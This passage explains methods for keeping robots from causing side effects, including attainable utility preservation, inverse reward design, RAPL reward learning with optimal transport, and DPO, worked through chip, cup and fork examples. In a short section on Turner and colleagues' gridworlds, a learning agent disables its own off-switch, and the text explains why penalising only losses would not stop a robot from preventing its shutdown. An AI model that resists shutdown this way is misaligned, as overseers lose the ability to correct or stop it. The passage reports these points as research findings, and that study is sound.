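The robot then trains on these variants in simulation, and the user watches videos of the resulting policies and picks a favourite. In one example, the user complains that the robot moves too fast, and the new code subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the speed exceeds a threshold. This is an explicit penalty like the one for crushing, except that a language model chose both the threshold and the weight.

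Srivastava and colleagues tested the system on 116 preferences, in 35 sequences of two to four comments, across five simulated environments. The trained policies had an average success rate of 87%, and users were more satisfied after 86% of their comments. The researchers also tested four pairs of comments on a real robot that stacked cubes, using policies trained in simulation. The success rate averaged 72.5% after the first comment and 80% after the second.

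A high success rate didn't always mean that the robot had done what the user wanted. The system sometimes mostly ignored an unusually worded comment and returned the old reward with only small changes, so the robot succeeded at the wrong task. Only 66% of the policies that users picked had the highest success rate among the options.

In one failure, the penalty's weight was too small. A user wanted the robot to push a ball along the table instead of picking it up. The reward included a penalty for opening the gripper, but the bonus for success was larger, so the most successful policies still picked up the ball. The user preferred a policy that pushed the ball gently but never got it to the target.

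With the chips, the user could ask the robot to hold the bag by its edge, and the code could reward a gripper position near the edge. The user would not need to estimate how often chips get crushed. But the user makes this request after seeing a bad attempt, so to avoid crushing real chips, the first attempt would have to happen in simulation. The simulator would also need to show the damage, because a user who never saw the chips break might not think to ask for a different grip.

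### Rules against changing the world

Each of these methods requires someone to name the harm. A general rule would instead discourage the robot from disturbing anything it doesn't have to. A rule that cancels the reward whenever an object not named in the task moves would protect a bottle next to the bag, but not the chips inside it, because the bag is supposed to move.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a subtler rule called attainable utility preservation. It starts from the observation that damage usually limits what one can do later. A broken vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. The robot therefore loses points when an action changes its ability to pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals:

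penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

new reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Here s is the current situation and a is the action the robot is considering. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the robot could still collect for auxiliary goal i if it took a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Dividing by the second sum expresses the change as a fraction of what the robot could achieve after doing nothing.

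"Nothing" means that the robot does nothing for one step from its current situation. Turner and colleagues call this the stepwise inaction baseline, and they chose it over two alternatives. Comparing with the starting state would penalize the robot for changes that happen anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing with a world in which the robot had never acted can give it an incentive to undo its own work. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have been destroyed without the robot.

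The original experiments took place in gridworlds, simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, usually 30 of them, and found that as few as five were enough. The agent didn't need a goal that described the side effect, because losing access to many situations affected most goals.

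The version that learned by trial and error failed in one of the five gridworlds, where the agent was supposed to leave its off-switch alone. The formula measures change only one step ahead. Since the agent could still disable the switch one step later, disabling it immediately counted as a minor change. One way to correct this is to compare simulated futures several steps long.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rule would apply to the chips. Each way of lifting the bag counts as a single action.

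| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After lifting by the edge | After lifting and crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve whole chips | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Put the bag in a cupboard | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Pick up something else | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Penalty | – | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The first column adds up to 2.6. If each lift earns 1 point and λ = 1, the gentle lift scores 1 − 0.3/2.6, or about 0.88, while the crushing lift scores about 0.54. The gentle lift scores higher because crushing is irreversible.

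The gentle lift also gets a penalty, because picking up the bag, as requested, is itself a change. Holding the bag makes it easier for the robot to put the bag away, but the robot has to set it down before picking up anything else.

Contamination of the water in the cup is irreversible, although somebody could replace the water. A rule that included the goal of serving clean water would penalize the contamination if the robot could tell clean water from contaminated water. But if the robot calculates Qᵢ from a camera image taken after the gripper has left the cup, Qᵢ is the same for both and the penalty is zero.

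Somebody can wash the fork's tines, so touching them reduces the robot's later options only slightly. Suppose touching them lowers the value of serving a clean fork from 0.9 to 0.8, and the other numbers are the same as in the chips example. The penalty for touching the tines is then 0.1, only a third of the penalty for moving the fork as requested. Washing the fork takes effort, which falls on the user unless the robot has to wash it.

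### Does the rule also penalise what the user wants?

Such rules penalise wanted effects along with unwanted ones. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue no other goal. Finishing the task therefore incurred the largest possible penalty, leaving a reward of 1 − λ. When λ was greater than 1, the agent never finished.

One reply is that the wanted change usually adds the same penalty however the robot brings it about. In the chips example, both lifts include the same 0.3, so it doesn't affect which lift the robot chooses, only whether it lifts the bag at all. Turner and colleagues also suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the robot begins to do useful work, which reduces the risk of deploying a robot that isn't cautious enough.

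This procedure can work for the fork. Suppose the handle grip succeeds in 80% of attempts and the tines grip in 95%, and each attempt incurs its full penalty even if it fails. The robot leaves the fork alone when λ is above about 6.9, uses the handle when λ is between 3.9 and 6.9, and uses the tines when λ is below 3.9. But if touching the tines changed the total by 0.05 instead of 0.1, no value of λ would lead to the handle grip. As the designer lowered λ, the first useful behaviour would be to pick up the fork by its tines.

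Another reply is to penalise only losses, as an earlier method called relative reachability does by counting the situations that become harder to reach. In the chips example, the robot would no longer lose points for making it easier to put the bag away, so the penalty for the gentle lift would fall from 0.3 to 0.2. Turner and colleagues also count gains because a rule that counts only losses would not discourage a robot from preventing its own shutdown to preserve its ability to pursue all its goals.

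None of these replies helps when the user wants the irreversible change itself, as when a cook asks the robot to crush the chips for a topping. With the penalty of 1.2 from the table and a reward of 1 for doing as asked, the robot would refuse if λ were above about 2.2. But keeping the robot from touching the fork's tines required a λ of at least 3.9, so a robot with a single fixed λ would either touch the tines or refuse to make the topping.

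### Treating the written reward as evidence

A robot that understood the cook's intention would not need to treat both kinds of crushing alike. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, tries to recover some of that intention from the reward the designer wrote. As Turner and colleagues summarise it, the method treats the written reward as an observation of the true objective. The robot asks which true rewards would have led a sensible designer to write this one, given the situations the designer had in mind:

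P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The first factor on the right is high if the written reward would produce good behaviour in those situations. Behaviour in other situations doesn't affect this factor, because the designer wasn't thinking about them.

Suppose a designer developed the reward for lifting with wooden blocks. The robot considers two possible true rewards equally likely: success alone, and success minus crushing. Blocks don't break, so a reward for success works equally well in both cases, and the fact that the designer wrote it says nothing about crushing. The robot should still give each possibility a 50% chance. Averaging the two gives

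success − 0.5 × crushing

The weight of 0.5 is above the threshold of 1/3, so the robot picks up its first bag of chips by the edge, even though nobody wrote a penalty.

If the designer had been working with bags of chips, the robot would infer something different from the same reward. Suppose a designer who cared about crushing would forget to mention it 10% of the time, and one who didn't care would leave it out 90% of the time. The omission then lowers the probability that crushing matters from 50% to 10%. The average weight on crushing is only 0.1, so the robot squeezes the bag.

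The robot can reason this way only if its list of possible rewards includes one that penalizes crushing. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about methods that guard against a set of possible rewards, saying we can't always assume the designer can specify a reasonable set. For the chips, the designer would have to anticipate that they might break, but wouldn't have to decide how bad that is.

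The base policy in the real experiment learned from demonstrations, without a written reward. If a robot treated the demonstrations as evidence in the same way, the squeezes among them would suggest that squeezing is acceptable.

### What the state of a room can show

People also leave evidence of their preferences in the places they live. Shah and colleagues (2019), cited by Turner and colleagues, use the state of the environment at the start of the robot's task to avoid side effects. For example, an intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have taken care to walk around it, since otherwise somebody would probably have knocked it over.

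The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the same scene would be if nobody cared. Suppose the robot starts with a 25% chance that the household minds about crushed chips. A careful household would leave the bag whole 95% of the time, and a careless one 60%. Finding a whole bag then raises the chance to

(0.25 × 0.95) / (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.60) ≈ 35%

With the same two possible rewards as before, the average weight on crushing rises from 0.25 to 0.35, just enough to make the edge grip the better choice. A whole bag is weak evidence because it may be whole only because nobody has touched it. If the bag had spent a week in a crowded drawer, where a careless household would have left it whole only 20% of the time, the chance that this household cares about crushing would rise to about 61%.

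Turner and colleagues note that this approach assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation. That assumption is reasonable for whole chips if the robot has a feature for them. It is harder to apply to the water, because clean and contaminated water look alike. Forks stored in a drawer with their handles towards the front might suggest where people prefer to hold them, although people might just be keeping the drawer tidy. A fork already lying in the bowl shows that somebody wanted it there, but not how gently they put it down.

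## How is a reward that penalises these violations learned from human rankings?

Users can usually say which of three lifts they liked best, even if they can't say how many successful lifts would make up for a crushed bag of chips. Tian and colleagues' method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), builds a reward from such judgements. For each ranking, the user watches three videos of the robot and orders them from best to worst. The user gave 20 rankings for each of the chips, cup and fork tasks, using videos of the base policy. Asking for so few saved time, since collecting 200 rankings for a single task took about a day.

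RAPL follows an idea from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a reward from good behaviour. The idea is that the right reward is highest when the robot's behaviour is indistinguishable from what the user would ideally do. RAPL can therefore score the robot by comparing its behaviour with a video that the user likes. But the comparison needs a measure of similarity that reflects what the user cares about. For example, when a gripper lifts a bag from a table, most of the picture is the same whether it holds the edge or the middle.

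An ordinary image network may not provide such a measure. Tian and colleagues tried one trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, and they suspect it kept the details needed to rebuild an image rather than those that mattered to the user. Some earlier video-matching rewards tuned the network by imitation, which requires a record of the robot's movements. RAPL tunes the network with the rankings alone, so it needs only videos.

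### From a ranking to a distance

Suppose the user ranks video i above video j, and j above video k. RAPL takes this to mean that j is more like i than k is. Let d(i, j) be the distance between two videos, calculated from the representations of their frames. The probability that the ranking comes out this way is then

P(j is closer to i than k is) = exp(−d(i, j)) / [exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k))]

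This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. The probability is 0.5 if j and k are equally far from i, about 0.73 if k is farther than j by 1, and about 0.95 if k is farther by 3.

Training adjusts the image network φ to maximise these probabilities over all the rankings. Videos end up close together if the user values them alike and far apart if not. In the simulations, the network was a ResNet-18, a standard network for recognising objects in photographs. Tian and colleagues replaced its last layer with one that outputs 32 numbers and trained only that layer. Training could therefore change how the network's existing features were combined, but it could not add new features.

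The user ranks the videos from best to worst but doesn't say which ones look alike. Treating "better" as "closer to the best" makes sense for two edge grips and a squeeze, but less sense for one edge grip and two equally bad squeezes. The user has to rank one of the squeezes second, and training then pulls that squeeze towards the edge grip, relative to the other squeeze, for no good reason.

### How far apart are two videos?

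RAPL measures the distance between videos with optimal transport, the branch of mathematics concerned with the most efficient way to move a quantity from one arrangement to another, such as filling a set of holes from heaps of earth with as little carrying as possible. Each frame of the first video is a heap and each frame of the second is a hole. If each video has T frames, every heap and hole has size 1/T.

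Let c(t, t′) be the cost of moving one unit from frame t of the first video to frame t′ of the second. This cost measures how much the representations of the two frames differ. One common choice is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two lists of numbers. A transport plan μ specifies the amount μ(t, t′) that moves between each pair of frames. The best plan, μ*, solves this problem:

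minimise Σ c(t, t′) μ(t, t′)

subject to

Σ μ(t, t′) = 1/T over all t′, for every t

Σ μ(t, t′) = 1/T over all t, for every t′

where no amount may be negative. Because the two videos have equally many frames and each frame has the same weight, there is always a best plan that gives every frame exactly one partner. The problem therefore comes down to pairing the frames with as little mismatch as possible. The distance is the average mismatch per pair:

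d(i, j) = Σ c(t, t′) μ*(t, t′)

*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* prints this formula with a minus sign in front of the sum, which conflicts with the Bradley–Terry formula above. With the minus sign, a greater mismatch would make two videos count as more alike, and training would push the user's favourites apart. The intended distance is almost certainly the positive sum, because Tian and colleagues minimise that sum elsewhere in the paper to find the preferred video closest to the robot's.

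Solving the transport problem exactly is usually too slow for long lists of numbers, so RAPL uses an approximation:

minimise Σ c(t, t′) μ(t, t′) − ε H(μ)

Here H(μ) = −Σ μ log μ is the entropy of the plan, which is higher when the plan spreads its weight more evenly over the pairs of frames, and ε (epsilon) sets how much the entropy counts. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves the new problem quickly. It starts from a table with the entry exp(−c(t, t′)/ε) for each pair of frames, then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1/T. The result is close to the exact plan when ε is small, but a large ε spreads each frame's weight over many frames of the other video, so even two identical videos end up some distance apart.

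### An example with two frames

Imagine three two-frame videos of the arm lifting the bag of chips. Two invented numbers represent each frame. The first is lift progress, from 0 on the table to 1 fully lifted. The second is contact position, which is 0 at the top edge of the bag and 1 at the middle.

| Video | First frame | Second frame |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred edge grip | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second edge grip | (0.1, 0) | (1, 0) |
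| Squeeze | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

The cost of matching two frames is

c = (difference in lift progress)² + w × (difference in contact position)²

The weight w stands for everything that training can change about the network. Suppose it starts at 0.01, so that the grip hardly affects the comparison. Untuned networks may often start out like this. In *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots with an off-the-shelf image network. When the robots failed, they usually followed the general motion of the demonstration but missed details such as lining up the gripper with the object. The researchers suspect that the distance between frames depended more on the arm's movement than on such details.

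In the example, the best plan pairs the two videos' first frames with each other and their second frames with each other. Each pair contributes half of its cost. The distance from the preferred video to the second edge grip is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005, whatever w is. The distance to the squeeze is 0.5w + 0.5w = w.

Now the user ranks the preferred video first, the second edge grip next and the squeeze last. The table below gives the probability of this ranking for three values of w.

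| w | Distance to second edge grip | Distance to squeeze | Probability that the edge grip is closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.501 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 3 | 0.95 |

At w = 0.01, the probability of the ranking is barely above 0.5. A higher w increases this probability, so training raises w. With the misplaced minus sign, the probability at w = 1 would be 0.27, and training would lower w instead.

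Training on rankings can also lower the weight of irrelevant features. Suppose the representation has a third number, for the side from which the arm approaches, with its own weight v. If the arm comes from the left in the preferred video and the squeeze, but from the right in the second edge grip, the distance to the second edge grip is 0.005 + v, while the distance to the squeeze is still w. Training on the same ranking then raises w and lowers v. But if both edge grips come from the left and the squeeze from the right, training raises v as well, and the reward will penalise an approach from the right even though the user doesn't care about the side. The ranked videos therefore have to vary in the things that don't matter to the user.

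### Where is the penalty?

Once the network is trained, RAPL keeps it fixed and scores the robot's own videos with it. The reward of frame t is

reward(t) = −Σ c(t, t′) μ*(t, t′)

where t is a frame of the robot's video, t′ is a frame of a preferred video, and the sum runs over t′. Adding up the rewards of all the frames gives minus the distance between the two videos. In the simulations, Tian and colleagues had ten preferred videos and compared each of the robot's attempts with the closest one.

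The table shows the total reward for three ways of handling the bag. In the last one, the arm holds the bag by the edge but never lifts it, so both frames are (0, 0).

| What the robot does | w = 0.01 | w = 0.25 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts by the edge (second edge grip) | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Lifts by the middle | −0.01 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Holds the edge, never lifts | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

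The formula has no term for crushing. The squeeze scores low because the gripper is not where it was in the preferred video, and it scores equally low whether or not any chips break. The cup would not need a rule about contamination either. A gripper inside the cup scores low if the tuned network represents it differently from a gripper on the handle. The user therefore has to recognise the better video but does not have to name the harm.

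The weight w has the same role as λ in a written penalty, but the rankings determine its size. At w = 1, the robot would get more reward for leaving the bag on the table than for squeezing it. A user who would rather have crushed chips than none can correct this by ranking the edge lift first, the squeezing lift second and the failed lift last, which makes a lower w more likely. If training uses one such ranking and one of the earlier kind, and the weight on lift progress stays at 1, the best value of w is about 0.25, and all three behaviours score in the order the user wants. If the ranked videos included no failed lift, nothing would stop w from rising past 0.5, above which squeezing scores worse than doing nothing.

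The transport plans can also show whether the network has learned what the user cares about. Tian and colleagues compared plans in a simulated task where the user wanted the robot to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. The tuned network's plan for two videos that the user would like matched early frames with early frames and late frames with late ones. Its plan for a liked and a disliked video spread the weight evenly, because every frame of one was about equally far from every frame of the other. Networks that had not learned from rankings produced blurred plans in both cases.

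### Why not learn the score directly?

The more common way to use rankings is to train a reward model, a network that turns what the robot does directly into a score. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula, which is again a Bradley–Terry model:

P(A is preferred to B) = exp(Σ r(A, t)) / [exp(Σ r(A, t)) + exp(Σ r(B, t))]

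Here r(A, t) is the score at moment t of video A, and the sums run over the whole video. Training adjusts r to make the user's choices likely. This method requires no preferred video and no matching, and with enough data r could represent almost any reward. But Luu, Kim and colleagues note that learning a good reward model often takes hundreds to thousands of comparisons.

The bag of chips shows one reason why. Suppose the score of a frame is a × lift progress + b × contact position, and training has to find a and b. The preferred edge grip has a total score of a, and the squeeze has a total of a + 2b. The probability that the user prefers the edge grip is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(2b)). If the user prefers it, training correctly makes b negative. But a cancels out because the bag rises in both videos, so the ranking doesn't show that lifting is good. If a were negative, the robot would score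 best by leaving the bag alone. The user would have to rank some failed lifts as well for training to learn a.

RAPL penalises a robot by 0.5 for never lifting the bag, even before the user has ranked anything, because the bag is lifted in the preferred video. That video supplies the right values of all the features at once, so the rankings are needed only to learn which differences matter.

Tian and colleagues argue that a reward model has to learn both which features matter and how to turn them into a score from the same rankings. In RAPL, the transport formula computes the score, so all of the user's feedback can go into learning which features matter. They also cite earlier work showing that reward models suffer from causal confusion, meaning that they base the score on something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the ranked videos. In their simulations, heat maps of the reward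 model's network showed that it relied heavily on the robot arm and the background. They trained only the last layer of the network in both methods, so RAPL's advantage could not have come from training more of it.

Counting only rankings slightly favours RAPL, because the preferred videos are also human input. In the simulations, these were ten expert demonstrations. If a user can pick the preferred videos from those already ranked, they require no extra work.

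Another method that needs few rankings, from Luu, Kim and colleagues, starts with ten labelled pairs of short clips and uses optimal transport to label thousands more. It matches whole clips instead of single frames, using a network already trained on a very large number of videos. If one new clip matches the better clip in a labelled pair and another matches the worse one, the method labels the first as better. It adds up the evidence from all ten pairs, throws out labels that are too uncertain, and trains an ordinary reward model on the rest. In the main simulations, a program with access to the true reward supplied the first ten labels.

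That method doesn't change the video network, so for the chips it would work only if the network already represented an edge grip and a squeeze differently enough for the matching to separate them. RAPL can learn the difference from the rankings if the features it combines encode that difference even weakly.

### Short violations

Every frame has the same weight in the transport problem, so a violation that lasts only a few frames has little effect on the total. Suppose a video has 100 frames and the gripper dips into the water for five of them. The other 95 frames are identical to those in the preferred video. If the cost is the cosine distance, it can't exceed 2 for any pair of frames. The two videos are therefore at most

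(5 / 100) × 2 = 0.1

apart, however well the network is tuned. A harmless difference of 0.1 in every frame would cost just as much. Even compared with a perfect copy of the preferred video, the Bradley–Terry formula would give the dip at most a 52% chance of being judged farther away. More rankings would not help, because the limit comes from the length of the violation.

This is an inference from the formula, and none of the experiments tests it directly. It may not have mattered much for the chips or the cup, because an arm that grips the middle of the bag or the rim of the cup keeps holding it there for the rest of the lift. It is more likely to matter for the fork, because holding it by the tines takes up many frames, while a fall from 30 centimetres lasts only about a quarter of a second. The drop may still lower the reward in other ways, for instance because the arm never moves down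 to the bowl. Even so, dropping the fork from too high will probably lower the reward less than holding it by the tines.

### Order and timing

The transport plan also ignores the order of the frames. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the demonstration shows a robot staying in one state for two frames and then moving to a second state. Another robot moves to the second state and goes straight back. Both videos contain the same three frames, so the second robot gets a perfect score. Similarly, a robot could lift the bag of chips by the edge, put it back on the table and still match a video that ends with the bag in the air.

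Huey and colleagues construct a similar case on a grid, where an agent that visits all the subgoals in reverse order earns as much reward as one that visits them in the right order. In the three household tasks, most wrong orders are physically impossible, since the fork can't be in the bowl before the arm has put it there. Order would matter more if the user wanted the robot to rinse the fork first, because the frames of rinsing and placing might match perfectly even if the robot rinsed the fork after placing it.

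Timing, however, affects the score even when the user doesn't care about it. Suppose a preferred video has four frames, two with the bag on the table and two with it lifted, all with an edge grip. If the robot hesitates, its video might have three frames with the bag on the table and one with it lifted. One of its table frames must then match a lifted frame in the preferred video, which adds a penalty of 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. With w = 0.25, a squeeze at the right pace also adds 0.25, so a careful pause and a crushing grip would be penalised equally.

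Huey and colleagues tested how much timing matters on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. They kept the first fifth of each demonstration at its normal speed and made the rest five to ten times faster. Robots trained with the plain transport reward then earned on average only 4% of the expert's return, which depends on how soon the robot succeeds and whether it stays successful. Huey and colleagues cite Tian and colleagues' work as the source of this reward but used an untuned image network. Their result is evidence that the matching step works poorly when the timing is off, but it doesn't show how RAPL would do with a network tuned to a user's rankings.

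Fu and colleagues suggest matching each frame only with frames from about the same moment in the demonstration, and comparing short runs of frames instead of single ones. With both changes, the average success rate on nine simulated tasks was 61.1%, compared with 35.5% for the better of two versions of the plain transport reward. But the method assumes that the robot moves at about the same speed as the expert. When Huey and colleagues tested it with altered speeds, it reached only 11% of the expert's return.

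Huey and colleagues' own reward, called ORCA, enforces the order without fixing the speed. It estimates the probability C(t, j) that by time t the robot has gone through the first j frames of the demonstration in the right order:

C(t, j) = the larger of C(t − 1, j) and C(t, j − 1) × P(t, j)

P(t, j) is close to 1 when the robot's current frame resembles frame j of the demonstration. The reward at each moment is the probability that the robot has completed all the frames before the last one, multiplied by how closely its current frame resembles the last one. Robots trained with ORCA reached 50% of the expert's return in the same test.

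For side effects, though, ORCA could be worse than plain transport. Because its formula takes the larger of two numbers, the robot never loses progress it has already made. It could dip its gripper into the water, take it out and continue along the demonstrated path, losing only time. Plain transport would at least count the five bad frames. This too is an inference, although *TimeRewarder* (2025) reports a related weakness, that ORCA lets a robot skip frames without a penalty.

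Another drawback of plain transport is that the reward for a frame depends on what happens later, because the transport plan covers the whole video. Fu and colleagues point out that two attempts with identical beginnings can earn different rewards for those beginnings, which can make reinforcement learning less stable. This matters less when the reward only has to rank finished videos, as it did for the real arm, because only the totals count.

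### Good grips that look different

A reward based on resemblance can also penalise something the user would have been happy with. Suppose the robot picks up the bag by its bottom edge. This keeps the chips as safe as holding the top edge, but the contact position is 2 on the scale used above. That is twice as far from the preferred video as the squeeze, so the penalty is four times as large. With w = 0.25, the bottom grip scores −1 and the squeeze scores −0.25.

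In this small example, further rankings would make the learned reward worse. If the user ranked the top edge first, the bottom edge second and the squeeze last, training could make that ranking more likely only by lowering w, which would weaken the penalty for squeezing. A real network has more features and might learn to represent the gripper's distance from the nearest edge.

A simpler solution is to add a video of the bottom grip to the preferred set. RAPL compares the robot with the closest preferred video, so the bottom grip would then score well without any change to the network. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses several demonstrations, because relying on one may penalise a robot that succeeds in an equally valid way. Its method scores each part of an attempt against these demonstrations and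 keeps the best result, so a robot can follow one demonstration at first and another later. RAPL, however, chooses one preferred video for the whole attempt, so a robot that combined the grip from one video with the release from another would lose points.

*TimeRewarder* reports that rewards based on optimal transport work well only when the robot and the demonstration start from nearly identical situations. If the bag lies on the other side of the table, every frame of an edge grip may differ from the preferred video, even though that video shows the same grip. Tuning the network should reduce this problem, just as a ranking lowered the weight v on the arm's direction of approach. This can work only if the ranked videos show the bag in enough different places.

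The same strictness helps when the robot does something bad that nobody thought of. If it tore the bag open, for example, the frames would probably look very different from the preferred ones, and the attempt would score low even though the user had never ranked a torn bag. Whether strictness helps or hurts depends on how the robot tends to depart from the preferred videos. The base policy had learned only a few modes for each task, so a user could see and rank most of its departures in advance.

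## Did the aligned reward change what the robot did?

A reward that scores videos sensibly is useful only if a robot trained with it behaves better. Tian and colleagues tested whether it does, first in simulation and then on the real arm with the chips, the cup and the fork.

### Simulated tasks with a known true reward

In simulation, a program stood in for the user and ranked videos by the true reward. RAPL and an ordinary reward model each learned from 150 of these rankings. Robots then trained by reinforcement learning on one of the two learned rewards. A run counted as a success only if the robot both completed the task and earned a high true reward.

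Of these simulations, the forbidden-zone task most closely resembles a side effect. Unlike the progress reward, RAPL gave low scores to videos in which the robot broke the user's rule. Robots trained with RAPL succeeded about 80% of the time, roughly as often as robots trained on the true reward. They reached 70% success after 10 rounds of training, while robots trained on the true reward needed 100. This may be because RAPL compares the robot with complete demonstrations, which contain hints about the way around the zone, while the true reward contains only a distance and a penalty.

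In this simple world, the ordinary reward model scored the example videos nearly as well as RAPL, and Tian and colleagues call it a competitive baseline there. It did much worse in a more realistic simulator, where a Franka arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. RAPL reached about 70% success, again close to the true reward, while no other learned reward got much above 10% with the same amount of training. Five of those rewards used the same transport formula as RAPL but with image networks that had not learned from the rankings, so RAPL's advantage came from tuning its network on the rankings rather than from matching frames.

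In a harder version, the table also held cubes and blocks of several colours. The simulated user wanted the arm to push the rectangular blocks together and leave the cubes alone. The true reward penalised the side effect of moving the cubes by subtracting 0.1 times the total distance they moved. RAPL had to learn this penalty from rankings. It reached about 65% success, while the alternatives again stayed at about 10% or below. The success rate doesn't show how well the arm left the cubes alone, because the true reward combines that with the pushing.

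Tian and colleagues also compared the learned rewards directly with the true one, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if two rewards rank the moments of a video in the same order, −1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The table gives averages over 100 videos. The last column shows the results for rewards learned from videos of the Franka arm but tested on a different arm, a Kuka.

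| Reward | Franka, two objects | Franka, clutter | Kuka, two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Transport, network trained to fill in hidden parts of images | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Same network, tuned on images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Transport, object-recognition network (ImageNet) | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Transport, network trained on first-person videos (R3M) | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

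A correlation of about 0.6 is far from perfect, but it was enough to train a successful robot. The correlations describe the order of moments within a video, so they don't directly measure whether a reward ranks a good video above a bad one, which matters more for the bag of chips.

RAPL's reward also worked for training the Kuka arm. Its success rate was comparable to that of the true reward, while the alternatives' rates were barely above zero. In the simple world, a reward learned from videos of a short stick pushing objects also worked with a longer stick. The success rate rose from about 60% to about 80%, since a longer stick is better at keeping objects together. RAPL had apparently learned more about the objects than about the robot's appearance.

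Fewer rankings made the results worse, but not drastically so:

| Rankings used by RAPL | Success rate, simulated Franka |
|---|---|
| 150 | about 70% |
| 100 | about 65% |
| 50 | about 58% |
| 25 | about 45% |

Giving the ordinary reward model 300 rankings instead of 150 helped somewhat. Tian and colleagues write that RAPL, with half the data, still outperformed it by 75%. If they mean a relative difference, the ordinary reward model reached about 40%, less than RAPL achieved with 25 rankings.

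These conditions were easier than those in a real kitchen. The simulated user ranked videos by the same quantity that the researchers later measured. The researchers also chose the videos so that true rewards were spread evenly from low to high, which requires knowing the true reward. The policies received the exact positions of the objects instead of camera images. Tian and colleagues used exact positions so that differences between robots would come from the reward alone, but this removes a difficulty that the real arm faces.

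### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning requires many trials, and there was no good way to run them for the real tasks. Tian and colleagues point out that accurate simulators are often impractical for deformable objects, and that reinforcement learning on real robots is still an open research problem. They instead used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which updates a policy using pairs of better and worse examples.

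Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed the method for language models. It starts from the earlier formula for training with a penalty on departures from the base policy, in which each new probability is proportional to the old probability × exp(reward / β). Solving that formula for the reward gives

reward = β log(new probability / old probability) + constant

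The constant is the same for every motion that starts from the same situation. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. For two ways of lifting the bag, this leaves

P(edge preferred to middle) = σ(β log(new edge / old edge) − β log(new middle / old middle))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and "new edge" is the new probability of an edge grip. Training changes the policy to minimise the average of −log P over all the pairs. DPO itself therefore needs no score for each motion, only a record of which one was better.

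A base policy might use the edge grip 40% of the time and the middle grip 60%. Before training, both logarithms are zero and P is 0.5. If training moves the policy to 70% and 30%, and β is 1, the two terms are 0.56 and −0.69. Their difference is 1.25, and P rises to 0.78.

Each update makes the preferred motion more likely and the other less likely, and it gives more weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. In the example, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.22 as the policy improves. Rafailov and colleagues report that a language model can degenerate without this weighting.

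How far the policy moves depends on how consistent the rankings are. If every ranking favours the edge grip, nothing in the formula stops the policy from moving all the way to 100%, whatever the value of β. If some rankings point the other way, the best policy satisfies

new odds of edge grip = old odds × (rankings for edge / rankings for middle)^(1/β)

The next table applies this to the base policy with 40% edge grips.

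| Rankings that favour the edge grip | New share of edge grips, β = 1 | New share of edge grips, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31% | 23% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 61% | 78% |
| 90% | 86% | 98% |

Rankings that are right half the time leave the policy unchanged. If they are wrong more than half the time, training makes the squeeze more common.

*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* prints the DPO formula with two errors. The first is that it divides the new probability of the preferred motion by the old probability of the other motion. This would be harmless, because old probabilities don't change during training, so the swap only adds a constant to the quantity that training works on. The second is a minus sign in front of a logarithm that training is supposed to maximise. Followed literally, the formula would teach the arm to do what the user disliked. The trained policies improved,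 so the software almost certainly used the original formula.

A Diffusion Policy adds a further complication because it doesn't calculate the probability of a motion directly. Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, describe a substitute called Diffusion-DPO. The computer adds random noise to a recorded motion, and both the new network and the base policy's network predict that noise. If the new network's prediction is better, training treats the motion as having become more likely.

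### How do 20 rankings become 200?

DPO needs a good number of rankings to work reliably. To save the user's time, Tian and colleagues used RAPL to produce most of them automatically:

1. The arm carried out the base policy in many random set-ups while cameras recorded it.
2. The user gave 20 rankings of these videos, and RAPL learned a reward from them.
3. The computer used that reward to put more of the videos in order, which produced 200 synthetic rankings.
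4. DPO trained the base policy on the synthetic rankings.

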